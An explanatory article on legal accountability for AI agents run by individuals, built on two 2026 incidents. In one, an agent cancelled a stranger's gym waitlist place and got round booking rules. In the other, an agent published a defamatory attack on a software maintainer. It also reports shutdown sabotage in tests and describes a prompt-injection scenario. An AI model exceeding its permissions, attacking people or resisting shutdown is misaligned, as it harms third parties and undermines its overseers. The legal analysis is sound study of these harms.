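# Accountability for AI agents owned by many individuals and cooperatives

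## Privately run AI agents and two incidents of 2026

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending messages or calling other programs, to reach a goal that someone gave it. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent bases each action on the result of the last and continues until it reaches the goal, fails, or hits a limit that someone set. Since late 2025, many individuals have run their own agents on home or rented computers. These agents act on systems that belong to others, such as booking sites, mail services and code repositories.

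Sooner or later an agent of this kind harms a stranger, who then needs to know who is liable and how to find that person. It also matters who was supposed to be watching the agent and who can be made to switch it off. These questions are usually easy to answer when the agent belongs to a large firm, even if the firm contests the answers in court. They are much harder to answer when the agent belongs to a small owner, meaning an individual, a small business or a member-run group.

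### From the owner to the person affected

According to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, a person sets up an agent by giving a large language model (the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude) a set of instructions and access to tools such as web search. Agent software is the program that connects the model to its tools, memory and accounts.

OpenClaw is the best-known privately run AI agent. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it under a different name in November 2025 and settled on its current name at the end of January 2026. It is free, and anyone may copy and alter the code. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Steinberger meant it for everyday chores such as managing calendars, summarising emails and sending reminders.

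By 2 March 2026 OpenClaw had 247,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and users had made 47,700 copies of it to work on. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* calls it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Neither figure measures how many agents are in use, since people star things they never install. Counting those agents requires scans of the internet. The Next Web also cites the magazine Wired, which notes that most people have never used an agent. OpenClaw's users include hobbyists, but also freelancers and small businesses looking for customers. Chinese companies including Tencent have announced services based on it. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks.

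An OpenClaw agent's software runs on a computer, which may be the owner's laptop or a server rented from a cloud company. Whoever runs that computer is the host. The software also needs a model. Most owners pay a model provider, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) or OpenAI, and the software calls the provider's model over the internet. An owner with a powerful enough machine can instead download a model that its maker has released and run it at home. The agent can act only where it has access, so the owner gives it passwords or access keys for email, calendars, messaging apps and whatever else the work requires.

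Last, the owner writes instructions in ordinary English. A file named SOUL.md describes the character and principles the agent should follow. The owner can also add "skills", which are folders of directions for particular tasks. Strangers wrote many of the available skills. After that, the owner mostly messages the agent through a chat app.

The agent works in a loop. The owner sends a goal, and the agent software passes it to the model along with the instructions and a list of the available tools. The model returns an action, such as a request to a booking site. The software carries out the action and sends the result back to the model, which returns the next action. The owner sees little of this unless they look. An owner can also schedule tasks, so that the loop starts at set times without a message from anyone.

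An agent with broad access and loose instructions can do things its owner did not expect. In February 2026 a computer science student, Jack Luo, said that he had set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents. He later discovered that it had opened a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches.

ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, points out that permissions, access to tools and human-defined guardrails still constrain such software. In a private installation, however, the owner defines the guardrails and may have no training for the job. OpenClaw can run inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach, but even version 2.0, released in August 2026, leaves it off until the owner turns it on. One of the project's maintainers, who goes by Shadow, warned people who cannot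 use a command line that "this is far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely".

A chain of parties runs from the owner through the agent software, the model provider and the host to the service on which the agent acts, and finally to the people who use that service, who have agreed to nothing and may not know that an agent is involved. Nobody in the chain necessarily sees all of it. The model provider receives its model's input and output, the host has a machine running, and the service receives requests from what looks like an ordinary customer. The companies are also separate businesses with their own interests. Anthropic, for example, did not write OpenClaw, and in April 2026 it cut Claude subscribers off from the software because of what their use cost, according to The Next Web.

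Three legal terms cover most of the ways someone in this chain might have to pay for harm. Negligence is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the person was careless. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed, such as an employer's liability for an employee's negligence. The agent itself cannot be liable under any of them. The Next Web quotes Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, as saying that "only a legal person can be liable at law".

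### The Melbourne gym case

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that an AI agent had removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which carries the BBC's follow-up, dates the incident to April and identifies the agent's owner as Andrew Bird of Melbourne, who runs a company that makes documents with AI.

Bird ran OpenClaw on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and sent it requests through WhatsApp. He had already used it for his email, his calendar and restaurant bookings. He then asked it to get him into an often over-booked pilates class, which he told ABC was a "chore". The agent got him a place. It also found that the booking system would accept reservations months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed, and it made some reservations that broke those rules.

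Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent replied that it had cancelled the first person's place on the list, which moved Bird up to third.

This was possible because of a simple flaw in the gym's booking software. The software has an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that other programs can send to it. The commands for making a reservation and joining a waiting list checked that the sender was the customer concerned, but the command for cancelling a reservation did not, so a request on Bird's behalf could cancel somebody else's reservation.

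The same gap kept Bird from repairing the damage. When he told the agent to undo the cancellation, it answered that it could not, because the API refused any attempt to add another user to the list. The stranger would have to rejoin in person, at the back. Bird then asked the agent to draft an email telling the software's supplier about the flaw, and approved it for sending. According to The Next Web, nobody appears to have contacted the person who lost the place. The supplier told ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters.

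Accounts differ on whether Bird had asked about the waiting list before the agent removed the stranger from it. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, puts the removal after his question, as do SigmaLive and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). The Next Web, which quotes the chat messages at greater length, says ABC reported that the first cancellation came earlier, while the agent was testing what the system would accept. The agent's message ("I tested this") fits either order.

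Florian Roth, a security researcher, objected to the description of the agent as running loose, because Bird had asked to be moved to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to get there. The objection is much weaker if the cancellation came before that request. It still has some force, because SigmaLive reports that the agent had already told Bird it had got round the limit on advance bookings before he asked for anything more.

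The evidence for the episode is thin, consisting of Bird's account and the messages that ABC reproduced. Information Age found that many readers doubted Bird because he makes his living from AI products. He has since deleted the blog post in which he first told the story, without saying why, and he declined to speak to the BBC. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), took the report seriously. A notice from ASD (2026) treats the episode as an example of specification gaming, in which a system achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. But all the notice's facts about the episode come from ABC.

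Steinberger told Information Age that the case was "pretty fun". He said that any agent software could have done the same, and that the latest models from the leading laboratories will usually refuse such things. Claude Opus 4.6 came from one of those laboratories but was no longer among the latest models by August.

### The MJ Rathbun case

The second incident, in February 2026, involved an agent whose owner has not been named. The person harmed was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into a project's shared code. People download Matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI agent wrote and published hit piece* describes how a surge of poor contributions from AI coding agents had strained its volunteers. The volunteers introduced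 a rule that every change must have a human behind it who could "demonstrate understanding of the changes".

An agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change from its own GitHub account, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog that attacked him personally and accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy. It later posted an apology.

Nobody knew whose agent it was. With help from a reader, Shambaugh assembled its public GitHub records and published them on his blog, The Shamblog, in the "Forensics and More Fallout" instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. He took this activity as good evidence that the agent was acting without a person at the keyboard, though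 it did not show what instructions the agent had started with. Meanwhile, the agent kept submitting code to other projects and writing about its experiences. Shambaugh asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs.

The owner came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published parts of the statement in "The Operator Came Forward", a later instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The owner wrote that the agent was "a kind of social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps a program separate from everything else, and it had its own accounts so that the owner's personal data could not leak. The owner also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

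The agent's main instructions were to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The owner also told it to schedule its own recurring tasks, including checking for mentions of itself and responding to reports of problems, and to keep a blog that the owner could read instead of getting messages. The owner wrote five or ten words at a time. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the owner usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack on Shambaugh drew complaints, the owner wrote that the agent "should act more professional", which by the owner's account was the only response.

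The owner denied giving any instruction for the attack or reading the post before it went up. As printed, the denial continues "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably a slip for "did not".

The owner also released the agent's SOUL.md file. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God", instructs it to have strong opinions, and contains the line "Don't stand down". Its only stated rule is that the agent must not be an asshole or leak private information, and that everything else is fair game. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file is. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes a jailbreak, which is elaborate text that defeats its safety training, and the file contains none. It is also unclear who wrote all of it. OpenClaw's default version of the file includes an instruction for the agent to revise it over time, and the owner could not say when the lines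 about standing firm and championing free speech were added.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, review or approval from its owner. He put the chance that the owner directed the attack, or foresaw it and let it happen, at 20%, and the chance that a human was posing as an agent at 5%.

Shambaugh's evidence that the agent acted autonomously includes the speed at which long posts appeared, the obvious fabrications in them, and the contrast with the owner's writing, which has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent also attacked nobody else, whereas a troll might have. However, the owner is anonymous and could have invented the SOUL.md file or sent the agent messages at any point in the 59 hours. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story starting to spread widely,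 although Shambaugh thinks outsiders seeking a quick profit are more likely to be responsible than the owner.

These estimates come from Shambaugh, the target of the attack, who had no activity logs beyond what GitHub shows. He also describes at length the evidence against his view. The 75% covers two different possibilities. The owner may have written a combative file and neglected its effects, or the agent's own edits may have gradually made the file combative. Shambaugh gives no separate odds for these and thinks the truth lies somewhere in between.

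The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the owner did not explain why. Shambaugh suspects that the owner saw the reaction spread and was too interested in the experiment to end it. He asked the owner to shut the agent down and GitHub to keep the account up as a public record. The account then became inactive. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the account's profile carried a notice that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely", and that the owner deleted the virtual machine and the private server. The deletion stopped the agent and presumably destroyed any logs on the machine.

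### What a large firm supplies

A large firm that runs agents normally has a known address, money to pay damages, staff who watch the system, and someone able to switch it off. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring had missed the breach for a week, but there was no doubt about whom to hold to account.

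Neither small owner offered much of this. Bird was a customer of the gym, which could perhaps have traced the cancellation to him, but the person who lost the place could not. The public knows of the case because Bird talked about it. MJ Rathbun's accounts did not reveal who owned the agent. No one raised the question of payment in either case. The place on the waiting list was worth very little, but damage to a reputation can cost a lot, and nobody knows how much Rathbun's owner could have paid.

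Bird could monitor the agent through a WhatsApp conversation and Rathbun's owner could do so through a blog, but both learned of the harm only after it had happened. Either owner could have turned the agent off at any time. This did not help the stranger at the gym, because the cancellation was final before Bird heard of it. An earlier shutdown might have helped Shambaugh, but his only way to get one was to ask an owner he could not identify.

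## Who counts as the owner of an agent

Andrew Bird set up his agent, sent it requests, held the gym account and wanted the pilates class, so it was natural to call him the owner. In other cases, different people fill these roles. A woman might set up an agent on her employer's laptop, let her brother send it requests and have it book hospital appointments for their mother. If the agent cancels a stranger's appointment, "the owner" could mean the woman, her employer, her brother or their mother.

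Legal title, which is what lawyers usually mean by ownership, does little to identify an agent's owner. The software, the model and the rented server usually belong to others, so the person everyone would call the owner may hold title only to a text file of instructions. A rule based on title would miss that person and hold accountable companies that knew nothing about the agent's task.

The other candidates are the user, the beneficiary and the keeper. The user sends the agent a request at a given moment. The agent acts for the beneficiary, who may not know it exists. The keeper uses the agent on their own account and has practical control over it. People also speak of an agent's "operator". Scott Shambaugh used the word for the person who ran MJ Rathbun, but in EU law it covers a whole supply chain.

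### Deployers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on "deployers". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in "a personal non-professional activity". The term "operator" covers deployers, providers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives.

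Article 2(10), which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, repeats the exclusion in slightly narrower words. It exempts individuals from the deployer's obligations when their activity is "purely" personal and non-professional. A European in Bird's position, who only wanted a place in an exercise class, would therefore not be a deployer, but a freelancer who uses the same software to find clients would be. Because the exclusion depends on the activity, not the person, an agent that answers customers in the morning and books a restaurant in the evening may have a deployer for only part of the day. The word "purely" suggests that a task with both purposes stays within the Act, though neither provision expressly addresses mixed use.

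The Act's exclusion for personal use is a poor guide to who should answer for an agent, though there are good reasons to spare households the paperwork of a business. A stranger who loses a place in a queue to an agent's booking loses the same place whether the booking was for work or pleasure. *Recital 13* of the EU Act's explanatory preamble notes that using a system may affect people other than the deployer. The exclusion also removes only duties under the Act, and is no defence to a claim for damages in a national court.

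A hobbyist might count as a provider. The Act's definition includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even free of charge. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, and the personal-use exclusion applies only to deployers. It is unclear whether someone who connects OpenClaw to a model and writes a SOUL.md file has "developed" a system. That would be an odd reading, but the wording does not rule it out.

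### The German test for the keeper of a vehicle

Cars raised the same difficulty long ago, since they often belong to a bank or leasing company that never drives them. Germany's *Road Traffic Act* makes the *Halter*, or keeper ("vehicle holder" in Eileen Flügel's English translation), liable for accidents, and treats the owner and the driver as separate roles. The courts defined the keeper as whoever uses the vehicle on their own account and has actual control of it, as summarized in Lutzi's (2026) teaching sheet *Schema 2b StVG*.

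The test for who counts as a vehicle's keeper is economic, according to a guide to the case law by Krizic, then a law student in Bonn. It depends on how much practical control a person has for more than a very short time, not on a contract. The keeper uses the vehicle on their own account, which roughly means taking the benefit and paying the running costs. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH, applies a very similar test and takes control to mean deciding where and for what purpose the vehicle goes. The court considers this fair because a keeper must take every care, and nobody can take care of a vehicle that someone else controls. In rulings going back to 1970, the OGH has also treated the test as objective, so it does not matter whether people think of themselves as keepers.

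Someone who leases a car, uses it as they please and pays its running costs is its keeper, even though the leasing company still owns it. Someone who rents a car for a few hours or a single trip is usually not its keeper, because the car is still earning money for the rental company.

The distinction between owner and keeper can decide how much each party recovers. In *Haftung bei Kfz-Unfall* (2017), Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with a collision whose cause nobody could establish. A bank held title to one of the cars as security for a loan, and the borrower was the car's keeper. The borrower recovered only half of his own losses, such as the loss of use, because a keeper is liable for the risk his car creates on the road. The other side had to pay for the damage to the car in full, because that claim belonged to the bank, which was not the keeper.

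Applied to an agent by analogy, the test depends on who pays for the model and server and gets the benefit, and on who writes the instructions, holds the passwords and can stop the agent. Bird meets this test, as does MJ Rathbun's owner, who chose the agent's purpose and could delete it at will. The owner did not give up that control by leaving the agent to answer people by itself or by calling the project an experiment, since the test is objective.

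An agent chooses its own steps, which a car traditionally does not. German law already deals with this to some extent, since under the *Road Traffic Act* the keeper remains liable while an autonomous driving function is operating. The keeper of an ordinary car never had to be the driver either. A Swiss Federal Supreme Court formula, quoted in regress.admin.ch (2013), refers to control over the vehicle and, where relevant, over the people needed to operate it.

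The car analogy works less well for agents that a company hosts. Someone with a standing agent that has its own instructions and accounts resembles a person who leases a car. Someone who sends one task to an agent that a company runs for thousands of subscribers looks more like a customer who hires a car for one trip, and on the German reasoning the company would remain the keeper. Many subscriptions fall in between. The developer also has a continuing influence that a car's manufacturer lacks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) points out that an agent acts under nested instructions from at least two parties, because the developer's system prompt, a set of standing instructions, accompanies every user request.

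### Copies and swarms

Agents are harder to count than cars because an owner can copy an agent's files in seconds, give the copy different instructions, or let several agents combine their work and continue as a single agent. An agent can also start other agents by itself.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented story set in 2030. A householder taps "Yes" when the Claude app offers to speed up the home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which measure the network while others consult a service that uses OpenAI's GPT-7. A group of small, cheap agents running on Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, probe the router and nearby access points. Amazon's Alexa, which manages the home's devices, coordinates with them and reports after twenty minutes that the connection can be 60% better. Three months later,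 two FBI agents arrive. The home network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, through default passwords and known weaknesses, which the FBI agents call a felony.

The trail leads to an agent that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" and authorised one of the connections. Nobody acknowledges owning it. The Qwen agents, which had consulted an outside mapping service called MeshBoost, ceased to exist months ago. One could count the Claudes as a single agent, because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

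### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might want to establish for such a group. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human, while "thick" identity tells agents apart by picking out lasting units with stable and coherent goals.

Thin identity resembles the Know Your Customer rules, which require banks to establish who is behind a transaction. It must be established first, because a court cannot decide whether a person was careless until it knows whose agent acted. Arbel and colleagues expect concealment as well as missing information. In one version of their story, a single malicious user planned everything and tricked an innocent Claude. Even well-meaning owners would prefer agents that are hard to trace, because they can be held liable if an agent is traced to them. Starting a new copy of a model is also far easier than stealing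 a human identity.

Arbel and colleagues give two reasons why thin identity is not enough. First, a court may know which human is behind an agent but be unable to hold that person accountable, because they are dead, abroad or too poor to pay damages. The second, deeper reason is that a careful owner often cannot foresee or prevent what an agent does. An agent's goals come from its training, the system prompt, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working, and an owner who checked every step would lose the benefit of delegating. Arbel and colleagues compare holding only the owner liable to a legal system in which Walmart could be liable for an employee's murderous rampage but the employee could not, even though the employee knows the plan and can most easily abandon it. They argue that if agents pursue goals and respond to consequences, penalties that set back those goals should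 change what agents do, whether or not agents are conscious.

The argument for thick identity is that such a penalty has to hit the right target. It uses the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, of whom Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either succeeds, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, and only punishing both would work. It is hard to tell which case applies to AI agents, because copies may or may not share goals and researchers cannot yet read a model's goals from its internal workings. The proposed remedy is the "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run.

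Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, took the contrary view in a 2015 article that Arbel and colleagues quote. He wrote that because the law does not treat AI agents as having rights or responsibilities, the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings". People can choose a safer model, narrow an agent's permissions or decide not to run one, so on this view the law can influence what agents do by holding people responsible. Krook reaches a similar conclusion about crime. He considers holding agents themselves responsible but finds the idea unsatisfying in practice, and instead proposes liability for users, developers and the people whom agents hire.

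The disagreement is about how often harm comes from choices that no human could reasonably have prevented, and whether an agent can be penalized at all. The Walmart comparison is based on the assumption that it can. But while an employee has wages, savings and liberty to lose, a privately run agent generally has nothing of its own. Its owner would therefore end up paying any fine imposed on it, unless the law first let agents hold property, as the A-corp would.

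Some indirect evidence suggests that models respond to incentives. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour as legal penalties change, though the models lose nothing real. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed. This suggests that the existence of other copies affects what some models try to preserve, but it does not show that the prospect of a lawsuit would make an agent more careful.

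Thin identity, which links an agent to its owner, has been missing for the small owners of 2026. Shambaugh could easily tell MJ Rathbun from other agents, but he needed to know who owned it. Strict liability for keepers, as in German traffic law, would also make careful owners liable, so a stranger harmed by an agent would at least have a claim.

### Agents that are lent, stolen or hijacked

An owner who lets a friend use an agent for an afternoon is still its keeper, because the agent runs at the owner's expense and the friend's control is brief. Under the *Road Traffic Act*, a vehicle keeper who lets someone else use a car remains liable even, Krizic notes, when the borrower goes beyond what the keeper allowed. If the friend takes the agent over for a month, pays for the model and rewrites the instructions, the friend becomes a keeper too, and possibly the only one. The OGH regarded a person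 who took over a car and its keys for two weeks as at least a co-keeper. An owner can also lend an agent by handing over a copy, which is impossible with a car. The friend is then the keeper of the copy, unless it still uses the owner's passwords and model account, in which case both are probably keepers.

An owner who lends an agent needs records. In *Anordnung einer Fahrtenbuchauflage für ein Firmentaxi* (2026), the Munich Administrative Court (VG München) refused to suspend an order that a taxi owner keep a driver's log. A speed check had recorded one of his cars 21 km/h over the limit, and he had not responded to requests to name the driver. The court reasoned that sensible keepers make sure they can show who had actual control of the vehicle at a given time. This should be easier with an agent, since stored chat messages can show who asked for what.

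A child who runs an agent on a parent's account is its user, but the parent is its keeper because the parent pays, holds the account and can close it. The answer is less clear if a fifteen-year-old pays for a separate account out of pocket money and writes the instructions alone. A purely factual test would make the child the keeper, since the child bears the cost and controls the agent, but Krizic explains that such a test would undercut the protection German law gives to minors. Courts could instead ask whether the child was mature enough to understand the responsibility, as they do with other wrongs by minors, or require the parents' involvement, as with contracts. Requiring the parents' involvement protects the child better, but it may leave an injured stranger with no keeper to hold liable if the parents knew nothing.

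An account key is a code that lets software charge its use of a model to an account, and a thief who copies it can run an agent on another machine at the victim's expense. The thief is the keeper because they chose the agent's purpose and gave it its instructions. The victim pays for the thief's use and can cancel the key only after noticing the theft. In German vehicle law, an unauthorised user is liable instead of the keeper, but the keeper is also liable if their fault made the use possible, and Krizic confirms that carelessness is enough. By analogy, someone who left a key in publicly visible code might share the liability. The analogy is imperfect because the victim never had this agent, so the stolen key is closer to a fuel card than a car. The theft also defeats a simple attempt at thin identity, since the provider's billing records lead to the victim instead of the thief.

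An attacker can take over an agent without stealing a key by hiding instructions in a web page. Suppose an owner asks an agent to compare prices, and one of the pages contains an instruction, invisible to human readers, to forward the owner's email. The model receives the page and the owner's request together as text and may follow both. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Krook lists it among the ways an agent can depart from what its user asked.

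If an attacker uses hidden text to steer an agent for a few steps, the owner is still the keeper, because the agent runs on the owner's machine with the owner's passwords and the owner can stop it. The attacker is a wrongdoer and may be liable as one, but is not the keeper. But if the hidden text rewrites the agent's instruction file so that it keeps taking orders from the attacker, the attacker has taken control. The case then looks like unauthorised use, and it matters whether the owner was careless with permissions.

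When one agent starts another, the keeper of the first is also the keeper of the helper if the helper runs on the same person's accounts. Under an objective test, that person is the keeper because they pay for the helper and can shut it down, even if they never knew it existed. The seventeen copies in the home-network story therefore have the same keeper as the original Claude, however one counts them. Whether that keeper is the householder or the company behind the app depends on how much the householder could decide. MeshBoost is the keeper of its own agents because it runs them for its own business. Another agent that consults them is like a taxi passenger, who uses the taxi without being its keeper.

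Agents can also pass work to people. Krook reproduces a listing from RentAHuman, a site where agents hire humans, in which an agent asked for someone to bring "my human David" a Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club. David is the beneficiary and, if the agent runs on his account, also its keeper. The person hired to deliver the Pepsi has no keeper and is accountable for their own acts.

This rule for helpers depends on whose account the helper runs on. A helper may have no keeper if it pays its own server bill in cryptocurrency, out of reach of the person whose agent started it. The rule also can't be used to determine who kept "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", because nobody in the story knows whose account it ran on.

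## What the owner owes when an agent does harm

Keeping an AI agent does not by itself make someone liable when it harms a stranger, although the keeper is the obvious person to sue. German traffic law makes a car's keeper pay for accidents without proof of carelessness, but neither the United States nor Australia has a general rule of that kind for AI agents. Claimants there have to rely on older forms of liability, which differ in what a claimant must prove.

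Most legal writing on agents concerns American law, but Australian law would probably govern a claim against Andrew Bird, the owner in the gym case. Australian and American negligence law share English roots, so the American arguments are a fair guide to the issues a Melbourne court would face, but not to how it would rule.

### Blaming the agent

In October 2025, California enacted AB 316, which bars owners from arguing in their defense that an agent caused the harm on its own. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), the rule applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system. It has no exception for personal use, so it covers hobbyists as well as companies.

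In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of nobody who had won a case with this defence. It gave the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

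AB 316 gives claimants limited help, because they still have to prove every element of their claim and the defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that the bill would exclude such evidence, but the enacted text expressly allows it.

MJ Rathbun's owner wrote that they did not know why the agent had decided to attack Scott Shambaugh. A California court would reject this as an argument that the agent was to blame. But the owner could use much the same facts to argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen the attack, which is a valid defence to a negligence claim.

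### Negligence

To win in negligence, a claimant must show that the owner owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and so caused them a foreseeable loss. The Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, is one way to decide how much care is reasonable. It treats a defendant as careless only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm (Herbosch 2025, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*). In symbols, the defendant was careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss.

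Suppose checking an agent's draft post takes $2 worth of its owner's time, and one unchecked post in a thousand does someone $10,000 of damage. The expected harm is $10 a post, so it is careless not to check. If only one post in ten thousand did such damage, the expected harm would be $1 and the owner could reasonably skip the check. But nobody has a good estimate of the probability of harm for a particular agent with particular instructions.

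An owner can be careless when setting an agent up, giving it a task, or supervising it afterwards. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare careless supervision to an employer's failure to train or supervise staff. Their broader concern is that much of the law makes liability depend on what someone intended. Since AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, people could escape liability by having an agent act in their place.

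Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which judge conduct by what a reasonable person would do, not by what anyone actually intended. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and use it to a standard of reasonable care, even where a human acting alone would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly. Using an AI agent in place of a human one should not reduce the care a person owes.

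The strongest case against Bird concerns the task he gave the agent. He asked it to move him up the waiting list after it had told him that it had got round the gym's limit on advance bookings. A reasonable person who had read that message would probably have told the agent to keep to the gym's rules. Herbosch argues that a user's accountability should grow with their ability to make an informed choice about using the system, which would count against Bird because he runs an AI business.

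The claim is weaker if the agent cancelled the stranger's place while testing the system, before Bird asked about the list, as The Next Web reports. The stranger would then have to argue that Bird was careless to connect the agent to his gym account without requiring it to ask before doing anything it could not undo. But Bird had no reason to suspect that a customer's account could cancel other people's places. The flaw was in the booking software, and a court could put much of the fault on its supplier.

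The stranger's bigger problem is that the loss is small. Courts in both countries are also reluctant to award negligence damages for a purely financial loss or an inconvenience, and the stranger might not have got into the class anyway. Herbosch suggests borrowing a method from medical malpractice, in which a court multiplies the full loss by the probability that the defendant's fault caused it. If the class was worth $30 and the person at the top of the list had a 60% chance of getting in, the claim would be worth $18.

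### What "you respond, dont ask me" does to a claim

The harm was to Shambaugh's reputation, so his natural claim is for defamation. In American law, a private person must generally show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about them and was at least negligent about whether it was true. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

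Some of the post would be hard to sue over. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes Shambaugh's complaint that the post called his decision discrimination and accused him of prejudice. A court might treat those words as opinion, since anyone could look up the facts of the decision on GitHub. He would have a stronger claim over the factual errors that The Shamblog describes as obvious hallucinations, if any of them damaged his reputation.

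He would also have to show that the owner was at fault. The owner's usual reply to the agent's reports, "you respond, dont ask me", would help him a great deal. The agent was checking in with its owner, who told it to stop, and this weakens the argument owners often make that nobody can watch an agent all day. Reading a reply before it went out would have taken a minute or two, so the burden of precaution (B in the Hand test) was small. The message also makes it hard to argue that answering critics was outside the agent's job.

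It does not settle the matter, though. The owner could say that the message was about routine technical comments, that the agent had never attacked anyone, and that permission to reply is not permission to write 1,100 words about a volunteer's character. It is also unclear whether the owner sent such a message about Shambaugh's rejection, because the owner's statement describes only what they "usually" did. Shambaugh would want the chat logs, and would have to show that a reasonable owner, if asked, would have stopped the post, which shouldn't be difficult.

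The agent's SOUL.md file is evidence about its setup. If the owner wrote the file's combative lines, a hostile reaction to rejection was easier to foresee. If the agent added some of those lines, the complaint would be that the owner let it rewrite its own instructions and did not check the changes. The file required the agent to tell its user about any changes, so the owner may have been told.

The claim gets stronger after publication. Once complaints arrived, the owner knew what the agent could do, but gave it one mild rebuke and left it running. The Shamblog notes that the attack stayed online even after the agent apologised. A reasonable owner would have taken the post down that day. But Shambaugh could recover only for the extra harm the delay caused, and by then many people had already read the post.

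If a court treated Shambaugh as a public figure, the owner's inattention would help the defence. An owner who never read the post did not know it was false, and it is hard to show that someone recklessly disregarded the truth of a statement they never saw. Ayres and Balkin want objective standards to close this kind of gap. They would require anyone who uses a language model for risky purposes to take care both in writing the prompt and in deciding whether to publish the result.

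In their 2024 discussion of defamation, they assume that a person reads the output before publishing it. When another AI agent writes the prompt, they would apply rules modelled on product liability, which would direct the claim towards the designers. An owner who writes the instructions and then stops reading the output fits neither case neatly. Their general principle about supervision would still cover that owner.

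Foreseeability also changes over time. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that if agents break into systems more often, claimants will find it easier to argue that such breaches were foreseeable. The same should hold for attacks on people's reputations. Rathbun's owner could call the incident unprecedented in February 2026, but someone who gives an agent similar instructions now has a much weaker excuse.

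### The agent as an employee

An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer was careful. The claimant must prove that the wrongdoer was an employee, that the employee committed a wrong, and that the wrong fell within the scope of the job. Whether someone is an employee depends mostly on whether the employer controlled how the work was done. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong, so the doctrine does not strictly apply. Ayres and Balkin would extend it by analogy, attributing the agent's conduct to whoever is in the employer's position.

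That analogy counts against both owners. An assistant who is told to move the boss up a waiting list, and does so by crossing out someone else's name, is still doing the job, though badly. Rathbun's tasks included responding to comments and keeping a blog. Shambaugh believes the attack was meant to shame him into accepting the agent's code. If so, it was a means to the goal the owner had set.

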